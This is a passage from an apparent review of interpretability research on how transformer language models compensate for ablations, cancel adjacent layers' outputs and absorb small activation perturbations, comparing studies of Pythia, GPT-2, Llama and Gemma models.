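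Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and similar units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The contributions of 68 of them changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these pushed more toward the right answer as the core signal weakened. For one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line shows it pushing against the right answer on true statements by 2.9 logits in the clean run, 1.8 at a dose of zero and 0.6 at −1. Its existing opposition shrank, rather than the neuron switching on when the signal disappeared. The weights alone also predicted fairly well which units would respond most strongly, as expected if the connection exists before any ablation.

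They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven contributed more to the right name as the name movers' signal weakened. The copy-suppression head responded most strongly, with a slope seven times as steep as the next steepest.

But such a slope does not prove that a head opposes the answer in the clean run. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backup heads together already supported the right name, and they supported it more strongly after the name movers were removed. This added support produces the same slope as weakening opposition, but it counts as functional repair even if it grows in proportion to the loss. The straight lines are therefore evidence against a mechanism that switches on only when a component is removed, but not against repair. They are also only approximate. Lines fitted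 to doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at doses in between, but a gentle curve fitted those points much better.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The choice of replacement changes the length of the stream and the signal that later components receive. Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements for the output of another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The table shows how often the LayerNorm scale was larger in the clean run than in the ablated run, which made normalization amplify what remained after the ablation.

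| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Tokens with a scale ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 100% |
| Mean | The head's average output | 98.75% |
| Resample | The head's output on another text | 90.66% |

On these tokens, the head's output probably pointed the same way as much of the stream, so removing it shortened the stream. Zero ablation puts nothing in its place, while a resampled output restores some length. But the three methods don't always differ this much. When applied to one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, they changed the scale by similar amounts.

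A zero ablation can send a strong signal for the wrong answer instead of removing the signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Under the dose formula, replacing the 6 with the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, well past the neuron's value for the false statement.

Mean ablation avoids this on average but not for every prompt. If another pair has activations of 6 and 5, replacing the 6 with an overall average of 4 gives a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues applied the formula to two name movers in GPT-2 small. The typical dose under mean ablation was close to zero for both, but for one of them, 40 percent of prompt pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1. Two studies that remove the same head can therefore give the model quite different inputs, which may explain some of the noise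 in self-repair.

Any of these replacements can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of such states, as the part due to LayerNorm seems to be. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale constant.

Unnatural states probably don't explain all of the response. Ahmad and colleagues found it even at doses between −1 and 1, which keep a core neuron between its values on two real statements. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the three neurons they checked. The overall state may still be unnatural, because the rest of the network is processing the original statement while the neuron has its value from the other one.

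Compensation can occur even when components are damaged but still working. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a crude version of a common way to compress models. On the name task, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Compensation in larger models

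The same study measured compensation in six Pythia models of different sizes. In each model, the experimenters ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of that name's lead. They then split the model's response to the ablation into weaker copy suppression, changes in other heads, changes in MLPs, and normalization. Subtracting these four from the lost contribution gives the remaining loss, apart from rounding. A negative loss means the right name ended up further ahead than in the clean run.

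| Pythia model | Lost contribution | Weaker suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
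| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss. In the 410M model, most of the compensation came from weaker suppression, whereas in the 1B and 1.4B models it came from other heads. The three larger models made up for less than half of the loss. These results come from a single task, so they don't show that large models compensate less in general.

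Gupta and colleagues found that normalization offset only 1 to 15 percent of the lost contribution, below the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda found. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between two logits, which rescaling usually affects less than it affects a single logit.

The total change across heads can be small even when individual heads respond strongly. In the 12B model, the changes in other heads added up to only 0.07 logits. But when the experimenters held the 34 heads with the strongest helpful responses at their clean outputs, the loss grew by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel in the total, though they haven't tested this.

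In the 1B model, one kind of compensation could replace another. A single backup head supplied most of the helpful response, but freezing it at its clean output made the result only 0.10 logits worse. When the experimenters also froze the copy-suppression heads at their clean outputs, the result was 0.82 logits worse, about the size of the lost contribution. The suppression heads had probably not responded at first because the backup head had already restored the prediction they act on. Freezing a component can therefore lead to an underestimate of its role, as ablating it can, because other components may compensate.

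### Why would a model compensate at all?

Nobody removes a model's heads in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce this ability. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found it in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They speculate, but haven't tested, that training updates occasionally break components, which would reward robustness in a similar way.

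Some compensation may be a by-product of a mechanism that is useful for other reasons. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's predictions on ordinary text by correcting overconfident repetition. We therefore don't need to assume that its weakening after an ablation serves a separate purpose.

Gupta and colleagues offer a related explanation for the effect of model size. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the other name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. They suggest that these models rely more on late suppression to correct the excess, and so have more suppression to release. In the clean run, the suppression heads lowered the lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. But the excess disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens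 instead of the other name.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea called iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the current prediction instead of performing one step of a fixed procedure. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the earliest one usually does it and writes a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task.

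Two of their experiments fit this idea. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. When they added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input, the head's direct effect shrank in proportion to the amount added.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the idea, that losing the retrieval heads' output is enough to make backup heads contribute more. They blocked that output from reaching selected backup heads but not the rest of the network. On average, the selected heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, so the trigger must involve other components as well.

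Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, seem to be an exception to self-repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to contradict this. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced that ability by only 4.7 percent in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2 large, which the paper attributes to compensation. But other induction heads may already have been doing the same work before the removal.

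In four other models, removing the five induction heads had a larger effect. The damage from removing those five, plus the damage from separately removing the rest of a larger group they belong to, was well over the damage from removing the whole group at once. When components back each other up, removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that it did 1.9 times as much for the name movers and their backups. Those four models therefore show little sign that the rest of the group acts as a backup for the five heads.

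## Do layers cancel what the layer before them wrote?

In many current models, layers partly cancel what the layer before them wrote, even in ordinary runs with nothing removed or injected. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often write vectors that point partly in opposite directions, and they interpret this as each layer correcting the one before it. Later measurements suggest a more general cause. In most of these models, the MLPs weaken most of the directions they read, whichever layer wrote to them. An injected vector would usually shrink for the same reason.

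### The opposing outputs

Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between everything one layer adds to the residual stream at a token and everything the next layer adds. They report an average of about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens. This opposition between adjacent layers appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

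If two outputs have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The later output still points mostly in a different direction, since its component at right angles to the earlier output has 98 percent of its full length.

The true average is probably smaller. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the original study, and found an average of −0.133 over the layers where the effect is concentrated and −0.034 over all adjacent layers. The strongest pair reached −0.229.

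Patrawala and colleagues used two null models to check whether such values could arise by chance. The simpler one treats the outputs as random vectors. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.016, and a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean.

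But real outputs are not spread evenly over all dimensions. In the layers concerned, 500 to 800 directions account for 80 percent of their variance, so the other null model pairs real outputs of adjacent layers from different tokens. Their cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below the mean. This also rules out a tendency of one layer to write against the next regardless of the token. It doesn't rule out a common cause, because the same content could push the two layers' outputs in opposite directions.

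Training produces this opposition between adjacent layers. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5 percent of pretraining. The opposition began to appear by 21 percent, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread to more layers.

### Scaling the previous layer's output

To test for a direct cause, the experimenters rescaled the vector a that one layer writes at some token. They gave the next layer an input that contained (1 + α)a instead of a, with α between −1 and 1. At α = −1 the vector is missing, at 0 the run is unchanged, and at 1 the vector is twice as long. They measured the cosine between a and what the next layer wrote.

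The cosine fell almost linearly as α rose, so the next layer does respond to a. At α = −1, where a was missing, the cosine became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers. This means the next layer was writing in the direction of a, which would add some of it back.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements offer a simpler explanation. They removed the previous layer's output vector from the next MLP's input and compared how much the MLP wrote along that vector with and without the removal. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP wrote about 0.14 of the vector's length along it when the vector was absent. When the vector was present, the MLP wrote 0.276 less, which left a small net opposition of −0.135. If the response is linear, doubling the vector would lower this to about −0.41.

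The apparent boost at α = −1 is therefore what the layer would write along a anyway, without its usual cancellation. Similarly, in the ablation experiments, a neuron that normally cancels a head's output stops doing so when the head is removed.

The scaling test also has no control direction, so a layer that weakened every direction by the same fraction would produce the same straight line. The test shows that the next layer responds to a, but not that it treats a differently from anything else in its input.

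### What the eigenvalues mean

Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian analysis to test whether the next layer shrinks all of *a* or only parts of it. They replaced the layer's Jacobian J with its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and computed the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are at right angles, and the opposing fraction along each one is the negative of its eigenvalue.

We assume for now that J is symmetric and consider a deviation of length 1 along an eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is −1, the layer writes −1 along that direction and cancels the deviation. If it is 0, the deviation stays at 1. If it is 0.5, the layer adds 0.5 and the deviation grows to 1.5.

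A deviation usually has components along many eigenvectors. Suppose it has a component of 0.8 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 and a component of 0.6 along another with eigenvalue 0.5, so its total length is again 1. The layer removes the first component and increases the second to 0.9. The opposing fraction is 0.64 − 0.18 = 0.46, but the deviation has lost only a tenth of its length.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The experimenters then picked, for each case, the fifty eigenvectors that contributed most to a, which together held a little over 15 percent of its squared length. In fifty cases where adjacent layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues of these eigenvectors clustered near −1 and near 0.5. In fifty cases without opposition, they clustered around 0.

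Patrawala and colleagues concluded that the next layer reverses some parts of the previous layer's output and reinforces others. The abstract of their 2025 version called the reversed subspace small. The revised version describes the reinforced subspace as the smaller one, which fits better with three quarters of the eigenvalues being negative.

The analysis rules out shrinking every direction by the same factor. But the directions it covers hold only a small part of *a*, and the choice of cases favours the result. A layer that strongly contracts *a* tends to produce a negative cosine, so selecting cases by their cosine also selects contracting Jacobians.

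### What the symmetric part leaves out

An eigenvalue of −1 means full cancellation only if the layer writes nothing sideways. Consider a two-dimensional layer with the Jacobian

J = [[−1, −2], [2, −1]].

The symmetric part of the response matrix is minus the identity, which has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so every direction counts as fully corrected. But the layer responds to a deviation of (1, 0) by adding (−1, 2), which leaves a deviation of (0, 2), twice as long as the original and at 90° to it.

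Real layers are far from symmetric. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. A random matrix of this size would have about 99 percent, so we can conclude little from that figure alone.

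Their other, more informative measure compares the directions a layer is most sensitive to with the directions in which it responds. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for a pure rotation. In Llama, the overlap for the layer's own response, excluding the skip connection, stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The symmetrized eigenvalues therefore show how much a layer opposes a deviation along the deviation's own direction, but not whether the deviation gets shorter.

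### Is the previous layer singled out?

Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the Jacobian analysis on the same text and model. They also passed two comparison directions through the same Jacobians, the same layer's output at a different token and a random direction. The table shows the results for cases where adjacent layers opposed each other. The percentages refer to the fifty eigenvectors that account for most of each direction.

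| Direction | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above 0.25 | Opposing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's output | 37% | 29% | 0.34 |
| Same layer's output at another token | 41% | 16% | 0.35 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | 0.31 |

The next layer opposed the output from a different token at least as strongly as the output it had actually received. It can't have been correcting the previous layer's mistake, because the previous layer had not written that output there. Even a random direction met almost as much opposition. The main difference was in the positive eigenvalues, where the actual output's share was almost twice that of the other token's output. If the next layer treats any part of the previous layer's output specially, it may be the part it reinforces.

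This general opposition seems to come from the MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues had already found that MLP outputs oppose those of both the MLP and the attention block before them, whereas attention blocks in different layers tend to reinforce each other. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. One measures how much of one direction is present in the input, and the other is a gate that controls how much of it the neuron passes on. The neuron writes the product along its output direction.

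The usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate doesn't shut completely. SiLU, for example, gives 1.76 for an input of 2 and −0.27 for an input of −1. A neuron that writes along the same direction it reads therefore strengthens that direction when its gate is open and subtracts a little of it when its gate is closed. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 62 to 83 percent of gates were closed at a typical token, and in most of these models most neurons wrote at least roughly along the direction they read. Together, the small subtractions outweighed the additions. On average, the next MLP wrote against a random direction by 15 to 46 percent of its length.

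An intervention supports this account. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting the negative part of the gate function to zero. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In control models with the same extra training but an unchanged gate function, it ended at −0.170. The result was similar in a single run with Llama 3.2 1B, where the average cosine ended at +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control.

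Prediction loss was 0.165 higher than in the controls for Qwen and 0.341 higher for Llama, and these models had not fully recovered by the end of training. So the negative part is useful to a model that has learned to rely on it. Small models trained from scratch without the negative part did about as well as ordinary small models. But the ordinary ones had not developed cancellation either, so we can't tell from this comparison whether cancellation is useful.

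Cancellation can also occur without gated MLPs. In Pythia-160M, which has none, it occurs because many active neurons write against the direction they read. GPT-2's MLPs also weaken what they read, but each layer still writes so much along the previous layer's output that adjacent outputs reinforce each other. In Phi-3-mini, each layer adds a component that is the same for every token, which hides a weak cancellation. Removing this component changes the average cosine from +0.083 to −0.047.

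Some trained models show little or no cancellation. The average cosine was +0.187 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. *Loop-μP* (2026) trained ordinary transformers with 12, 24 and 48 layers and found that early layers wrote in the direction of nearby layers' outputs. The cosine was negative only for the last layers.

### Could normalization be the cause?

Patrawala and colleagues considered normalization as an alternative explanation. Normalization removes the stream's length from each block's input, so a layer might write too much when the stream is short or too little when it is long. Training might lead layers to overshoot and the next layers to remove the excess.

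They give two reasons for thinking that trimming doesn't fully explain the pattern. If it did, they would expect the next layer to reverse the previous layer's output as a whole, but the eigenvalues show that it reinforces some parts. The pattern also persists in models that normalize differently. It is stronger in Gemma 2, which normalizes each block's output as well as its input, and remains strong in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the output.

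The OLMo 2 result is more useful because that model's MLPs can respond to the length of the stream. It shows that cancellation doesn't require a normalized input. But OLMo 2's blocks write outputs of nearly fixed length, so they still can't adjust that length to match the stream's. Both models could still be overshooting and trimming in some form.

A model trained without any normalization would be a better test. The retrained GPT-2 models described earlier are unsuitable because ordinary GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern. Ordinary GPT-2 does use normalization, so normalization alone is not enough to produce the pattern.

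According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, normalization affects how strong the cancellation is, while the neurons' weights and gates determine whether the MLP's response opposes or reinforces a deviation. They did not analyse Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, so it is unknown whether closed gates explain the cancellation in those models.

### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation helps a model choose between interpretations. In their account, a layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next would keep "million" and cancel the rest.

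Patrawala and colleagues' indirect evidence comes from the tokens where cancellation is most common. They counted how many adjacent pairs in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine below −0.1. The average was 16.7 pairs for the token "202", 7.6 for "sustainability", and zero for the marker that opens a text. The count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding context. The hypothesis would predict more cancellation on tokens that depend heavily on context, as numbers and punctuation do. But these tokens also differ from others in frequency and in the length of their activations, and the researchers say they did not test the hypothesis.

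A test would have to identify the candidate features and show that the next layer removes the ones that don't fit. The cosine between two outputs can't show this because, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out, models probably store many features in overlapping directions. A layer that writes a new feature that happens to point partly against an old one would give a negative cosine even if it wasn't correcting the old one.

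The comparison with other tokens' outputs is evidence against the hypothesis that rejection explains most of the cancellation. Rejection could still explain some of it, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared whole outputs, and an average over thousands of dimensions could hide a few rejected features.

### What happens to an injected vector?

If MLPs weaken most of their input, they should also weaken most injected vectors. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured an average opposing fraction of about 0.245 for random directions, in cases chosen without regard to the cosine. If every layer opposed an injected vector this much, the vector would keep about 24 percent of its original component after five layers and 6 percent after ten. This assumes that no layer turns the perpendicular part of the deviation back toward the injected direction.

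The exponential decay that Hahami and colleagues observed in Llama 3.1 8B could therefore come from this general contraction, without any mechanism that detects an injection. Fernando and Guitchounts also found evidence of contraction in that model. In layers 5 to 19, 70 to 83 percent of the eigenvalues described shrinking. But nobody has measured the opposing fraction for the concept vectors in the injection experiment, and the average is a poor guide to any single vector, since the next MLP amplified 22 to 38 percent of eigenvector directions in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's ten gated models.

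A vector that survives the next layer can still be opposed by later ones. MLPs two layers later opposed a given amount of a layer's output 90 to 95 percent as strongly as MLPs in the adjacent layer did. The cosine between outputs two layers apart is nevertheless close to zero, because the layer in between has often removed some of the earlier output, and attention tends to write more in the direction of what is left.

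Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the previous layer's output beyond the original range, and found that the opposition usually began to weaken. They report this beyond twice the normal output in the main text, but at α > 2 in the appendix, which is more than three times the normal output because the scaled vector is (1 + α)a. They suggest that steering may need extreme strengths because it has to exceed what the next layer can correct.

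But normalization limits how much a pre-norm block can write against a long vector, so the opposition would weaken whether or not the layer corrects anything. A weaker cosine could also mean that the next layer wrote more in other directions while opposing the vector a as much as before. And the experimenters scaled a vector the model had written itself, so the threshold may not apply to an injected one.

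Cancelling part of a layer's output is also different from repairing damage. A layer that weakens injected and useful content equally, like the one in the earlier example that halves everything along one direction, leaves their proportions unchanged. To repair the damage, the layer would have to weaken the injection more than the model's own content, or later layers would have to restore the output in some other way.

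The same contraction can look like repair after an ablation. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's averages for Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.87 of a layer's output remains after the next layer in a clean run. If that output is missing from the start, the next layer writes about 0.14 of it, so the gap between the two runs narrows from 1 to about 0.73. None of these experiments measured whether the model's answer also moved back toward its clean value.

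## Do models absorb small disturbances, and is that error correction?

Trained language models often absorb small disturbances. Below a certain size, an edit hardly changes later activations or the output, while a slightly larger edit changes them abruptly. Interpretability researchers call the flat part of this response an activation plateau, and some regard it as a sign of error correction. The best evidence for their view is a small but consistent difference between directions that represent a concept and mixtures of those directions. But a plateau also appears if later layers leave small deviations unchanged and amplify only large ones.

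### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. When they started from an activation the model had produced, the output distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68 percent of its length. They found no such plateau when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution.

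Some of the flatness comes from their measure, the KL divergence, which rises roughly with the square of a small edit's size. But this applies equally to the artificial activations, so it can't explain the difference. Heimersheim himself warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that don't normally occur.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried to build more realistic artificial activations using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Their best method matched real activations in how often each latent is active and in the angles between latents, but the plateaus around these artificial activations were still weaker than those around real ones.

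In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word and replaced that word's activation after the first layer with a weighted average of the two prompts' activations. They gradually shifted the weight from the first prompt to the second and measured how far the final activation moved from that of the first prompt. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then settled near that of the second prompt. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved almost evenly. They concluded that prompts with different meanings occupy separate stable regions.

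In OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Normalization can produce a mild jump by itself. Halfway between two equally long vectors at right angles, the blend is only 71 percent as long as either vector, and its direction turns twice as fast as at either end. But untrained models also normalize, and they gave nearly straight lines, so this effect is probably small. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

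### A result that weakened

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that edits toward another real activation left the plateau at a smaller size than edits toward a random one. They took this as evidence that models are especially sensitive to meaningful directions.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. Moving from a state x toward a target y means adding a multiple of y − x, which also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim therefore built new directions from the difference between two other activations. With this change, directions from real activations had almost the same effect as directions from random activations with matching statistics. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result and that the choice of baseline might largely explain it.

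Lee and Heimersheim also found that directions with realistic statistics changed the output more than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. Comparing an ordinary direction with a uniformly random one of the same norm can therefore make the ordinary direction look special.

### Where do plateaus come from?

In 2025, researchers traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. When they froze the output of the attention blocks at its average over the whole path between two prompts, the plateaus hardly changed, but freezing the MLPs' output in the same way eliminated them. They also found that every layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper.

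The freezing test indicates that attention was not the main cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, although it could produce them. Each head uses a softmax to turn scores into weights, and a token's weight stays near 0 when its score is far below the others and near 1 when its score is far above them, so the weight changes quickly only in between. Normalization isn't necessary for plateaus either, since the LayerNorm-free version by Baroni and colleagues gave almost the same curves, although other parts of that model may have taken over LayerNorm's role during retraining.

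None of this shows that the MLPs erase small deviations. Suppose two prompts have states 10 units apart where the edit is made and 200 units apart at the last layer. Moving one state a tenth of the way toward the other creates a deviation of 1. If the later layers amplified all deviations equally, it would grow to 20, a tenth of the final distance. If they passed it through unchanged, it would stay at 1, or half a percent of the final distance, and the plot would look flat even though no layer had counteracted the edit.

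Distances do seem to grow in this way. Giglemiani and colleagues' edits in GPT-2 small had targets about 40 units away at layer 1, and Lee and Heimersheim measured an average of 82 units between real activations at layer 6. The freezing test can't show whether the MLPs normally cancel small deviations or amplify large ones. With the MLPs frozen, the skip connections carry the injected difference to the end and produce a nearly straight line in either case.

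### Why would a model need error correction?

The main theoretical reason to expect error correction is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

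GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.036. If 30 such features are active with a strength of 1, the readout for an inactive feature will typically be about 0.2 above or below zero. A single readout can tolerate this interference, but the errors can build up if each layer computes new features from noisy values.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how a layer could compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active, without using one neuron per pair. Each neuron computes whether at least two features in a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair gives an approximate answer for that pair. Because the answers are approximate, the construction for many layers alternates a computing layer with an error-correction layer, as *Near-Floor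 Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit of width about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the imitation works for all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs, provided that few features are active at any stage.

A simple correction rule would set every feature value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above it to 1. This removes interference of 0.2, but it also makes the network more sensitive to pushes in some directions than in others. A push of 0.6 along one feature crosses the threshold, so the rule raises it to 1. A push of the same length split evenly between two features at right angles gives each of them 0.42, so the rule sets both to 0. A push in a random direction is spread over thousands of features, so it has to be much longer to have any effect.

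If models correct errors this way, they should therefore be more sensitive to a single feature direction than to a mixture. This prediction comes from theoretical constructions with yes-or-no features, and trained models may work differently. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer having far fewer dimensions than features, so this alone does not show that the layer computes in superposition.

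### Testing single directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the last token's state at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping its length constant, and measured the length of the resulting deviation at the second-to-last layer. Each response is a median over 30 short web texts.

They obtained their main candidate features by averaging the differences within at least 30 pairs of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". This gave 33 directions for concepts, human languages and programming languages. They took 318 pairs of directions that were nearly at right angles, made them exactly perpendicular, and tested them.

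For each pair, they set a threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce. They then found the smallest rotation that crossed the threshold for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures. To summarize the results, they modelled the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p),

where the fᵢ are feature directions of length 1, the wᵢ measure the model's sensitivity to each, and F is an unspecified function. Suppose the two directions cross the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂, and a mixture crosses it at α. If φ describes the mixture, with 0° meaning only the first direction and 90° only the second, the model predicts

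(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as single directions after adjusting for differences in sensitivity. As p increases, the curve bulges outward toward a rectangle, and mixtures need a stronger push. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a sideways push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either direction alone. This factor is 1 at p = 2, about 1.12 at p = 3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

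The table shows the fitted exponents for Gemma 2 9B. The last column applies this factor to the median exponent.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched texts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0% |
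| Main axes of variation (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −1% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0% |

MELBO searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible, without using labelled texts. The random differences are the strictest control because they average the differences between 30 random pairs of activations, and so resemble the matched-text directions in everything except a shared concept. Their exponent near 2 suggests that the overall spread of the activations doesn't explain the result.

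The exponents for matched texts also stayed above 2 in five other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The experimenters varied the layers, the threshold, the texts and the measure of the response, and the mean exponent always lay between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned the directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain why an exponent of 2 would not be enough. The response would then depend on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the stream has dimensions, so it could not favour more feature directions than that over all their mixtures.

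The effect is consistent but small, at about 5 percent extra push for the best candidates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would pull the exponent toward 2. Their results from a toy denoising network with known features support this. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. However, the toy network suppresses small inputs by design, because its activation function cubes them. The test shows that the method can detect error correction, but it provides little evidence about how language models work.

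### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

Ordinary nonlinearity could produce the same pattern. Suppose some neurons respond to gender and others to wealth, each with its own threshold. To trigger either group, a push that mixes the two directions would have to be longer than a push along just one, even in a model with more dimensions than features and no interference to correct. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post similarly argued that the earlier results would follow, even without superposition, if the model behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim agreed that superposition needn't be the reason, but thought the results still required some kind of error correction.

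A slight negative overlap between the effects of two directions could also raise the exponent, because the mixtures always combined the directions with positive weights. In a purely linear network, if the later deviations caused by two equally sensitive directions had a cosine of −0.09, an even mixture would need 5 percent more push than either direction alone. Reversing one direction would make the mixture more effective than either alone. Such overlaps should average out in the random controls, but they might not for the matched-text directions, whose signs are fixed. There is no obvious reason for the overlap to be consistently negative. Repeating the test with one direction reversed would rule this explanation out.

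Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two further possibilities. Training may have made the model robust around the states that usually occur, without correcting individual features. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions, and later layers may move nearby states back onto it. An exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature, because their early attempts to find new features by searching for high exponents also turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

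### Do layers pull unusual states back?

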